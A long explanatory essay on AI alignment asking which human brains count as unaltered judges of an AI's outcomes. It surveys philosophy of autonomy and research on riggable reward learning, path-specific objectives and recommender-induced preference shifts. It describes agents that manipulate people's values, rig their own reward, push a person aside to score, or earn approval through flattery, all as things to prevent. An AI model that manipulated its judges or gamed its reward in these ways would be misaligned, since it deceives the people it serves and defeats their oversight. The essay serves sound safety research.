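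Adapting to circumstances is not always a fault. A violinist who loses a finger may set out to love teaching, and most people would admire her for it. Elster calls this character planning and considers it compatible with autonomy, or self-government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, autonomy's status as a basic moral and political value is very much a modern development.

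It is hard to say what separates the violinist from the fox. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three answers in Elster and rejects each as it stands. Elster sometimes calls the fox's change purely causal, but the violinist's change has causes too. He also says the fox's change happens behind his back, but people come to want food and sleep without consciously deciding to, and nobody thinks hunger threatens autonomy. A third possible answer is that the violinist's preferences follow from a higher-order preference, a preference about what to prefer.

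That third answer draws on a popular theory, which Gerald Dworkin developed from work by Harry Frankfurt. It holds that a person is autonomous if she can reflect on her desires and accept or change them in the light of higher-order ones. Colburn takes an objection from Marilyn Friedman, about a woman whose upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have disobedient wishes. The theory gives priority to her wish to be obedient, though her reluctance to wash the dishes looks more like her own. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues more generally that higher-order desires may themselves come from indoctrination, so they don't guarantee autonomy. For example, the man who listens to state radio may hate the neighbouring country and also be proud of hating it.

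Colburn attributes the difference to covert influence, meaning that the explanation for a preference must be hidden from the person who has it. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because they are out of reach. The violinist knows exactly why she has turned to teaching, and knowing doesn't weaken her resolve. This is a good test for propaganda, much of which would stop working on people who knew how and why it was made. But heroin works just as well on people who understand its effects, so a definition of "unaltered" that relied on this test would need a separate rule for drugs.

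John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) contains the best-known attempt to make history decisive, and is the source of the second half of the endorsement criterion. Quante (2012) explains in *Autonomous by default* that Christman started from Frankfurt and Dworkin and added a concern with how a person acquired a desire. Mele sets out Christman's conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy* (2020, first published in 1993). A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Christman adds that nothing may have inhibited her self-reflection at the time, and that this reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

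Without the added conditions, the addict could pass the endorsement criterion, since he may know how he came to love heroin and not mind. The conditions probably rule him out, because heroin interferes with the reflection that would have to approve of it. But then the endorsement criterion depends on the reasoning criterion to determine whose endorsement counts. It also conflates endorsing a value with endorsing how one came to hold it. Someone might be horrified by how a cruel teacher made her practise the piano and still want to keep her love of playing.

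Mele's best-known example, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), suggests that history matters even when two minds are the same. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has long chosen to. Her colleague Beth had a fuller life until their dean had brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Both are now equally satisfied with these values, yet Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous in having them. He objects to influences that bypass a person's capacity to control her own mental life, at least when she didn't arrange this herself and can no longer shed the resulting values.

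This is awkward for the proposal. If Ann and Beth would rate every future identically, replacing Beth with a second Ann would not change the AI's choices. A criterion that distinguishes them can matter for what people owe Beth, and for how they would judge a dean who did this to a whole faculty to win a vote, but it can't improve the score in the individual case.

Prior consent, the other half of the endorsement criterion, avoids some of these puzzles because the person decides before the change happens. But people can't always foresee what they are agreeing to. *Choosing for changing selves* discusses this problem using the example of a woman deciding whether to become a parent, which may change what she values. Should she decide by her present values, the ones she will have as a parent, or something else? Consent by her present values makes sense if she can imagine the later ones well enough.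 A six-year-old about to start school cannot do this, so the schooling example in the table meets the criterion only if the person endorses it afterwards.

### Legitimate change

In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable. The post is part of *The Value Change Problem*, a series on AI alignment whose thesis is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution came to have power. She likewise asks how a change in values came about, rather than whether the new values are better.

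Ammann's examples all end with someone loving jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, spends weeks listening, and slowly comes to appreciate it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley has no interest in jazz until a recommendation algorithm supplies one video after another. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate, Elsa's largely illegitimate, and Finley's somewhere in between. She bases this on how far each person determined the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it while it was going on.

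The ability to change course is a useful addition to the five criteria, because an observer can often check whether someone has it. The girl with the AI tutor could stop the lessons, ask another teacher and compare. The addict has lost most of this ability. The man with the state radio may never have had it, if the state jams every other station. Ammann accepts that her standard would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process somehow respected everyone's self-determination. She says she has not yet tested the standard on parenting and education, where children have little control over what happens to them and where most human values begin.

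On her account, legitimacy comes in degrees, but each person must be either included in a list of judges or left out. Designers could weight each judge by how legitimate their values are, but people would then fight over the weights too. It seems better to use her standard to decide what an AI may do to people, and a cruder one to decide who may judge.

### One true set of values, or a safe range?

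Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a perfect rule against damage would only partly settle which changes make a brain altered. He starts with crude ways of changing what people value, such as terrifying them with eternal torture, instilling crippling guilt, lying to them, or teaching them not to think rationally about certain topics. These methods take a lot of psychological force and do visible harm, so an AI could recognise them and disregard the values they produce. He puts heroin and wireheading in the same class. There are borderline cases, but he doesn't think they are the main problem.

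The main problem is upbringing. Human values come from genes together with parenting, schooling, law, religion, fashion and much else, and no single way of raising a child produces "true" human nature. Dearnaley suggests that the nearest thing to a unique answer is a childhood in the setting humans evolved for, a tribe of hunter-gatherers in Africa. People raised that way would know a lot about hunting and gathering but little about most of what an AI would ask them to judge. Hunter-gatherer cultures also differ a great deal from one another, so even this standard isn't unique. An AI could still steer people's values within the range that upbringing allows, without doing any damage.

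This argument works against anyone who hopes to find the one correct reading of "unaltered", but the proposal may not need one. Suppose three groups of healthy judges, equally free of damage, grew up in different surroundings and rate four futures as follows. The ratings are invented.

| Outcome | Judges raised in cities | Judges raised in villages | Judges raised in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
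| A world of cities | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| A world of villages | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Life spent almost wholly in virtual reality | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Brains rewired for contentment | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

All three groups reject the rewiring, so using any of them as the standard would prevent it. The choice between the city judges and the village judges affects what the AI builds, but neither result would be a disaster for the other group, so designers could choose between them at random without doing any great wrong.

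The third group creates a problem if the AI can influence which surroundings children grow up in before the judging time. The AI then does best to raise them in virtual reality, where it can earn a perfect score. When the three groups are equally large, cities still score higher on average than virtual reality, 0.73 to 0.43. But if eight in ten judges come from virtual reality and one comes from each of the other groups, virtual reality scores higher, 0.83 to 0.71. Dearnaley mentions people spending almost all their time in virtual reality as an outcome that a ban on damage would not clearly exclude.

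So a safe range is enough if every group of judges within it rejects the outcomes that people most need to avoid, and the AI has no influence over which group judges. Designers could also require an outcome to satisfy every group to some minimum degree. With a minimum of 0.5, cities and villages both pass and the other two outcomes fail. This protects against the choice of a bad group, as long as the range includes at least one good one, but it also lets any eccentric group veto any outcome.

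*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a later post by Dearnaley, supports the idea of a range. He defines human values as evolved adaptations and says that they give only a partial ordering of outcomes. They clearly rule out killing everyone but leave many other comparisons open, so many different utility functions are compatible with them. He expects societies in different circumstances to settle the open questions differently. A commenter replied that evolution also gave people a preference for their own tribe, and that concern for all of humanity came late and is unusual. If so, a range centred on evolved instincts might not be very safe.

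More fundamentally, there is reason to doubt that we can use evolution to decide which brains are fit to judge values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine the implications for AI alignment of arguments that question our values because of how they evolved. If people enjoy revenge because vengeful ancestors left more children, their enjoyment is no evidence that revenge is good. An ancestral brain would be unaltered in a historical sense, but that would not make it a better judge.

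Dearnaley worries most about technologies that could remove the limits on the range of human values. Upbringing can change those values only so far, but he expects that genetic engineering and brain implants will eventually be able to turn a person into something close to a machine that cares only about paperclips. He tentatively defines the range by biology, counting values that come from a gene pool that could survive in some natural environment with stone tools and excluding values that come from implants.

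He applies this rule to psychopathy, supposing that it is mainly genetic and affects 2 to 4 percent of people. If a society edited the genes away, psychopaths could still prosper in it if they reappeared, so by his rule the edited population is not a stable product of evolution. The AI would have to keep giving weight to what the missing psychopaths would have wanted. He calls this inconvenient, but it is a strong sign that the ability to survive with stone tools is the wrong test for whose values an AI should consider.

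Hibbard's fixed judging time removes most of this problem, because people who change their genes later don't change the judges. But the range that exists on the day the designers draw up the list still depends on how the people on it grew up. If children have been learning from AI tutors for ten years by then, the AI will already have helped shape its judges.

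## Can an AI's own influence on people be separated out?

Another definition counts a brain as unaltered if the AI that will act on its judgement has not influenced it. Of the six people in the table of criteria, only the girl with the AI tutor would then count as altered. The heroin addict and the man with the tumour could serve as judges, as long as the AI had no part in their condition. This is a poor test of who judges well, but it directly addresses the AI's motive for changing people, and nobody has to decide whether an antidepressant restores a brain or which upbringing is the right one. However, the AI's influence is hard to separate from everything else that shapes people.

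### How an action reaches the score

Suppose an AI runs a hospital and is scored on how people rate the results. It can treat the patients well, so that they rate their lives more highly (action → world → score). It can change what they value, so that they rate the same lives more highly (action → person → score). Or it can make them docile, so that it finishes its work sooner (action → person → world → score).

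There are three technical ways to keep an AI's influence on people from affecting how it is judged. The first is to use judges whose values its actions can't affect, such as the patients as they were before it started. Hibbard's fixed judging time does this, and so would a protocol that identifies the AI's user before the AI acts. The second is to use baseline judges, meaning the patients as they would be today if the AI had not influenced them. An estimate of what they would value is called a counterfactual baseline. The third is a path-specific objective, which gives the AI no credit for any benefit it obtains by changing people's values.

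| Route to a higher score | Judges out of reach | Baseline judges | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action to world to score | Open | Open | Open |
| Action to person to score | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Action to person to world to score | Open | Open | Closed |

### Rigging the answer

An AI that learns what people want while it is acting can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as their goal. The child can earn 10 points by a banker's standards if the answer is "banker", but only 1 point by a doctor's standards if it is "doctor".

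If the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them only reveals a fact. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, μ is a way the world might be, and h is the record of what the agent has done and seen. The right reward function depends only on μ, and the agent's record is merely evidence about μ.

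If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point by either career's standard. Asking her still yields 9, while asking the father yields 1, so the child asks her, although this is the worse choice by both standards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any riggable process, some relabeling of its reward functions produces this kind of loss.

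In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The process is then unriggable, because the child can't make "banker" more likely on average, but the child's choice still decides the matter when the parents disagree. A chess example shows why that can be dangerous. A coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win stays at one half, so it has rigged nothing on average. But it will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

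Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step subtracted 0.1 points. They compared an ordinary learner with one whose goal was fixed by what the mother would have told it if it had walked straight to her.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Learner with a counterfactual goal |
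|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Goes straight to the money: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: expects 4.9, truly earns −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Either answer equally likely from each parent | Asks the father, who is closer: expects 5.2, truly earns 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoids asking them because their answer would commit it to a goal worth less. An AI that had to follow people's verdicts only if it had consulted them might also avoid consulting them.

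An envelope illustrates the general repair. An agent that must maximise whatever reward someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot change its goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the goal is whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write in it but gains nothing by doing so. The first case corresponds to judges out of reach, and the third to baseline judges.

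The "true" earnings in the table depend on the default behaviour the designers picked. They picked walking east, which makes the mother's answer correct. If they had picked west, the father's answer would have been correct. The repair stops the agent from choosing its own goal, but the designers can still choose badly. They also have to choose before the process starts, since Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

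### Giving no credit for changed people

Neither kind of judge deals with the docile patients, because docility pays off through what the patients do. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a calculation that does. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Political beliefs are one of their examples. The agent scores an action *a* as

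U(a, Z_ā)

where ā is a default action and Z_ā is the course that the delicate part of the world would have taken under ā. In other words, the agent works out what its action would achieve if the delicate part had developed as though it had done nothing unusual. The hospital AI would therefore plan as if its patients had kept their old values and went on objecting to things. Any time that docility might save would not appear in its score.

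Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but it is blocked by a person whom the agent can push into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent assumes the person would still be in the way even after a push, so it sees no benefit in pushing and takes the long path. When the researchers made one move in ten random, the agent sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path because it was clear.

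This weakens an AI's incentive to make changes that people would welcome. Suppose an AI therapist helps a man overcome his fear of going outside. If the designers treat the fear as delicate, the therapist gets no credit for the walks he takes afterwards, so it has little reason to help him with the fear. Designers could leave the fear out of the delicate part, but then the AI could also gain from manipulating it.

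The larger problem is that an AI without a motive to change people may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Their own experiment, run in an existing simulation of article recommendation, does not meet this condition. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who got good recommendations came back more often. The simulation periodically replaced the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful, which favoured those that made users predictable. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. In a real system, the articles that someone finds most interesting might also radicalise him, and a recommender could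 supply them even if it gained nothing from radicalising him.

The calculation is also hard to check against reality. To measure a path-specific effect over more than one step, an experimenter would need a person who lives in the world the AI has changed but whose values develop as if the AI had not changed it. No experiment can provide such a person, so designers have to rely on simulation or further assumptions.

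### Penalising the change itself

Another approach is to measure how far a system moves people from a baseline and penalize it for the distance. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reported an early test. It used simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Each simulated user's preference was a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. Users chose more predictably when their preferences pointed in certain other directions, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences toward those directions.

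Carroll and colleagues used a recommender that showed items at random as their baseline, and called the changes in preferences that occurred under it "natural". They then trained some recommenders to maximise engagement alone, and others to maximise the sum of three measures of engagement, based on users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. The table shows the totals under each measure, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

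| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans for the long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term planner without a penalty got the most engagement by giving users things they would not originally have wanted. Adding the penalty reduced its engagement by about 30 per cent but sharply raised its ratings by the other two standards.

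The penalised systems were trained to raise the sum of the three measures, so its rise is not surprising. To test the harder case, in which the designer has no access to users' true preferences, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer how preferences change, using records of what users saw and chose. They then trained new long-term planners on the network's predictions. Judged by the users' true preferences, the planner with the penalty scored 15.52 on the sum of the three measures and the one without it scored 3.36. The network's own estimates were 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the two planners correctly but gave the harmful one more than twice its true score. These results come from a simulation that the researchers designed to reward manipulation, with users much simpler than people.

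### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on Bob the conspiracy theorist and Derek the reluctant poet grew out of the same concern. They extend the standard model of sequential decisions so that each action can change both the state of the world and θ, the person's state of mind, which determines how the person rates things. Under their definition, an AI influences someone if the likely course of θ differs from what it would have been had the AI never acted. They then compare eight objectives.

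| Objective | Whose values score each step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Turns Bob into a believer |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Permits any manipulation that leaves the person satisfied |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks values in, yet still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as they would have been without the AI | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
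| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, with no thought for later ones | Favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind the person could reach | Often permits only doing nothing |

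Developers commonly train chatbots on ratings that people give after reading an answer. Carroll and colleagues consider this similar to final reward, which lets the person at the end do the judging. Training this way can reward flattery or hiding information, as long as the reader ends up pleased.

Natural shifts reward is the version with baseline judges. Unlike fixed judges, they allow for how people's values would have developed without the AI. But if the AI had done nothing, Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so his baseline self gives the same bad advice as his initial self.

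ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It accepts a plan π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as someone in state of mind θ would count it. Among the plans that pass, it picks one that no other passing plan improves on for some states of mind without being worse for others. This permits influence that all of a person's possible selves would accept. But those selves include people whom the AI could produce only by brainwashing, and each of them gets a veto even if the AI never produces them. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

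The comparison covers eight objectives and a handful of constructed examples, so it doesn't rule out a better objective. But even a better formula may not remove one difficulty. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's example also fit a story in which the influence looks desirable. Suppose Bob dreads his first session with a physiotherapist but is glad of every later one. The mathematics is the same, yet most people would want the AI to book the appointment. A rule based only on whether the AI caused a change can't distinguish this case from the one with the conspiracy theories.

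### Allowing some influence

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) relaxes the demand that an AI have no influence at all. It measures the distance between the preferences a person is likely to have under the AI and those they would have under a baseline policy, then limits both the total distance over a period and the size of any single shift. A small change therefore no longer disqualifies a plan, as it does under the strictest objectives, which can leave an AI unable to act. However, a numerical limit treats the physiotherapist and the conspiracy theories alike if they change Bob's preferences by the same amount, so it works best alongside some test of whether a change is legitimate. The proposal also leaves the choice of baseline open, on the ground that culture and a person's stage of development affect which one is appropriate.

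Some researchers have begun to measure AI's influence on real people. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 200 adults to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a comparison group. In each of three rounds, participants read about somebody's dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their values. In the second round, the chatbot groups first discussed the dilemma with a chatbot, while the comparison group read a fixed answer compiled from the output of the same three models. The researchers report that conversation temporarily shifted participants towards values with a personal focus.

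This design isolates the effect of conversation, but it does not compare people who encountered AI with people who did not, because the comparison group read a fixed answer written by AI. If that answer also changed its readers' values, the comparison would miss the change, since it removes whatever the groups have in common. A designer who used this comparison group as the baseline would treat the influence of AI-written text as part of unaltered human nature.

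### Is there a world without the AI?

Dearnaley objects that no baseline of this kind is well defined. People and AIs form a single, strongly coupled system, and he thinks it is probably impossible to separate them and treat one as having no effect. Even simple AI has unintended effects. Chess programs, for example, have changed people's attitudes to chess and aspects of how they play it. It is hard to say what today's players would think of the game if the programs had never existed, and the same question would probably be harder to answer for AI that affects more of life.

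He considers two ways to define a world without AI's influence. In the first, humanity has banned AI, but people who had done that would probably be more cautious about risk than we are, so their values would differ from ours for reasons other than the absence of AI. In the second, AIs exist but carefully try not to affect anybody's values. This is even harder to specify, because an AI that does anything significant will affect people somehow and has many choices about how. Nobody can survey the people in either world, so whoever fills in the details has some freedom to decide what those people want. If an AI fills them in, it regains some of the control that the baseline was supposed to take away.

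The objection is strong against an exact baseline, but a rough one may be enough to exclude large manipulations. In the earlier example of three patients whom an AI could either cure or rewire, their unaltered selves rated the cure 0.8 on average and the rewiring 0.1. The rewiring could win only if the estimate of uninfluenced judges' ratings were wrong by at least 0.35 for one of the two outcomes. A forecaster can get this comparison right without knowing what people would think of chess without computers. But the cure with dependence, rated 0.85, beats the ordinary cure by so little that errors of 0.03 in both ratings could reverse the order.

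More generally, if every estimated rating is within some margin *e* of the true one, the outcome the AI picks can be at most 2*e* worse than the best available. This guarantee requires every rating to be that close, and an AI that searches through a vast number of outcomes is likely to find the few that the estimate badly overrates. Those may be strange futures about which a baseline provides little information. Carroll and colleagues accept that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice, and argue that where it is especially hard, designers should be more careful about letting an AI influence people.

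It also matters when the baseline starts. Farquhar and colleagues restart it from the current state at each decision, so the forecasts can be short and easier to get right. But if an AI accidentally turns Bob into a believer on Monday, Tuesday's baseline includes his belief as if it were natural, just as the agent on the path made use of a person who was already in the river. Small changes can also add up. If a rule allowed a shift of 0.001 a day on a scale from 0 to 1, and the baseline restarted every morning, people could move by more than a third of the scale in a year without the AI breaking the rule.

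A baseline that starts once, on the day the AI is switched on, would count the whole shift. It would also keep developing, which answers the worry in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) that a system tied to people's historical preferences becomes more misaligned as the world changes. But the forecast would have to cover decades of a history that never happened. After thirty years, that history would include many people who were never born and leave out many who were. Designers would have to decide whether an AI should answer to the people who exist or to the people who would have existed without it.

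## What can an unaltered brain tell an AI about an outcome?

Even after the designers have decided whose brains will judge and have kept the AI from changing them, they still have to decide which of a brain's responses counts as its judgement. When someone looks at a possible future, her brain may produce a reward signal, meaning activity that makes her seek more of the same. She may also feel pleasure, and she may say a number, as in Hibbard's procedure for exploring a future. If she has time to think, she may reach a considered verdict that differs from all of these. The choice matters because the AI will search for futures that do well on whichever response the designers picked.

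| Response | How to measure it | Future that would score highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Count how hard the judge works to see more | One that is hard to stop looking at |
| Felt pleasure | Watch her face, or ask how she feels | One that is delightful to look at |
| Spoken rating | Ask for a number | One that gets people to say a high number |
| Considered verdict | Ask again after time, information and argument | One that survives as much scrutiny as she can give it |

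### Working for it, enjoying it and saying so

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats would work for a brief pulse of current in the brain with no other reward. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes later experiments in which each rat was in a small box with a pedal that sent a pulse of at most half a second to electrodes in its brain. When the pedal did nothing, the rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it had to stand there to look out, and about five times an hour or less after that. With the electrodes in a rewarding spot, it pressed at least 200 times an hour, and in some spots as often as 7,000. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. To reach another pedal, rats would also cross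 a grid that shocked their feet. They put up with more painful shocks for the current than rats that had gone a day without food did for a meal.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews evidence that wanting, which effort measures, and liking depend on different systems in the brain. Greater effort for the current than for food therefore does not show that the current is better. Researchers measure liking in rats by their facial reactions. Like human babies, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In some rats, experimenters destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the regions that matter most for reward. These rats never ate, drank or pursued anything else of their own accord, but they licked their lips as usual when somebody put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats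 pursue food harder without making them like it more.

What people say can differ from both. Robinson and Berridge recount an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said both buttons gave a placebo and insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Edmund Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) that wanting and liking are not so separate. He says a single goal accounts for both, since an animal works to get the reward and feels an emotion when it succeeds. He calls the split an apparent one and connects "wanting" with approach behaviour that animals learn by association. If he is right, effort and pleasure probably match more often than the experiments on damaged brains suggest. Either way, the cocaine users would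 still be a problem for an AI that judged by effort.

Felt pleasure is just as open to direct manipulation as effort. Kent Berridge, in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), describes pleasure as the product of a small and fragile network of "hedonic hotspots". Researchers can already increase rats' liking for sugar by injecting drugs into these spots, and *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) maps one of them. If the judging time were fixed, an AI would gain nothing by doing this to people in the future. But a judge's pleasure while she looks at a future would still mostly reflect how pleasant it is to look at, just as people enjoy films about wars that they would hate to live through.

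### Choice blindness

Spoken ratings also have a problem, because people sometimes explain and defend choices they never made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises the first of the swapped-photograph experiments that Hibbard mentioned. Participants saw 15 pairs of women's faces, chose the more attractive face in each pair, and then received the photograph and explained their choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants missed 87 per cent of these swaps at the time, and 70 per cent even when asked after the experiment. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that later studies also found it in consumer and moral decisions.

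Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice when their choice has been swapped for another but keep quiet. They showed 41 people 30 pairs of photographs and asked which photograph in each pair had done better in a competition. In eight trials, the computer then displayed the wrong photograph for five seconds, and participants had to say why they had picked it. They objected to 56.4 per cent of the swaps. The researchers then explained the trick and asked them to point out the swapped pairs. Participants caught 92.1 per cent of the swaps either at the time or afterwards. Ten people had never objected, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen.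 Participants' pupils also widened at swapped pictures, even when they said nothing.

These participants were guessing the result of a contest, and people may be easier to fool about their own tastes. But a second experiment, in which 23 people chose the more attractive of two faces, also found that participants noticed swaps they didn't report.

If people really don't notice, their reasons give an AI poor evidence of what they value, and asking for more reasons won't help much. If they notice but are too polite or too puzzled to object, their brains contain the right answer but the method of asking fails to bring it out. Designers could easily recover much of this information by telling judges that mistakes may occur and asking them again at the end.

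A considered verdict is the best of the four candidates because it can take the others into account. A judge can notice that a future excites her, ask herself why, and decide that the excitement should not count. But nobody can tell from outside when she has thought long enough, and her verdict depends on what she believes about the future she is judging.

### What people value is mostly out of sight

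John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), imagines an AI that learns what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The AI doesn't yet know that he would care, so it doesn't point out the genocide, and he ranks this world about as highly as one without a genocide. He gives low ranks to other worlds, where mass graves are in the news. From these rankings, the AI may learn that he prefers genocides to go unreported.

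To show where the trouble comes from, Wentworth models a person as someone who maximises expected utility. Write X for the things in her picture of the world, such as trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, and D for what she has seen. What she values is a function u(X), but the most she can report is

E[u(X) | D]

which is her average estimate of u(X), given D. Most of X consists of latent variables, meaning things that she infers and never observes directly. A smile is visible, for instance, but the happiness behind it is not.

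Suppose she would rate a peaceful world 0.9 and a world with a genocide 0 (these numbers are invented). The AI shows her a cheerful world in which a genocide is well hidden. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a hidden genocide, so she rates this world 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. The AI then shows her a world that really is peaceful, but one picture includes a protest about missing people. She now puts the chance of a genocide at 20 per cent and rates this world 0.72. An AI that chooses the world she rates higher creates the one with the genocide, although her brain is unaltered and she reasoned sensibly from what she saw.

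The obvious fix is for the AI to put its own, better knowledge of the world into her utility function. This works for mass graves, since she and the AI both know what a grave is. But suppose she wants ghosts to be happy, and merely believing they are would not satisfy her. An AI that accepts her picture of the world will try to please ghosts, while an AI with an accurate picture will find nothing that this part of her values refers to. Wentworth considers this the main conceptual obstacle to alignment. For an AI to satisfy people's values, someone has to specify which things in the world, if any, their ideas refer to.

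Wentworth's point about ghosts applies to any idea that an AI with better science might break up or discard. It also applies when the AI has ideas that a person lacks. He notes that genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's world-model at all. Such a person could not have judged a future that depended on it, however much information about it she had.

Abram Demski, from whose posts Wentworth took the problem's name, replied that the solution should depend on what people want. Someone who doesn't trust an AI's beliefs has little reason to want it to act on them. An AI that believes the moon is made of cheese can make terrible plans even with a perfect copy of a person's utility function. But people's actual beliefs are a poor guide too, so Demski would have the AI use the beliefs that people would endorse on reflection. People have some practice at this, since they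 have often learned that something they cared about didn't exist and had to decide what to care about instead.

Asking judges can reveal values that can't be inferred from their behaviour. Wentworth cares about people his choices will never affect, so his choices can't reveal how much he cares. If an AI shows him two futures that differ only in how those people live, he can say which he prefers.

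### Thermostats and surroundings

Wentworth assumes that the person's picture of the world is in her head, and asks what it refers to. But what she wants may also depend on things outside her head. A commenter raised this possibility in a discussion of June Ku's proposal to derive an AI's goals from a description of human brains, using the example of a thermostat in which a metal strip bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. The thermostat keeps a room from getting too cold if the switch is connected to a heater, but does something quite different if it is connected to an air conditioner. Examining the strip would not reveal which of these the thermostat does.

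The commenter thought people are similar. A superintelligence whose first human was wireheaded might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first met humans in the environment they evolved in, it might conclude that they value nourishing food and healthy babies. The brains would be basically the same in both cases.

Ku replied that a brain can refer to outside things through its internal workings. Very simple systems refer only to their own sensory states, but a person can think of something as the cause of those states, and this thought is in her brain even if she is wrong about the cause. The phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals but still differ in meaning, so meaning can't consist only of what words refer to. The commenter accepted much of this but asked who decides that one interpretation of a brain is better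 than another. A being that could predict every particle in someone's head would not need to describe her as wanting anything. The commenter would ask such a being to model him by his own standards for what counts as a desire.

Neither fully persuaded the other, but designers can avoid part of the dispute by specifying the brain together with its surroundings at the time of judging. It then matters less whether the brain or the surroundings supply the content. Hibbard's version already specifies both, because it simulates judges inside a model of the present world. A record of the brain alone would leave more for an AI to interpret, and the AI could choose an interpretation that is easy to satisfy.

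### Siren worlds

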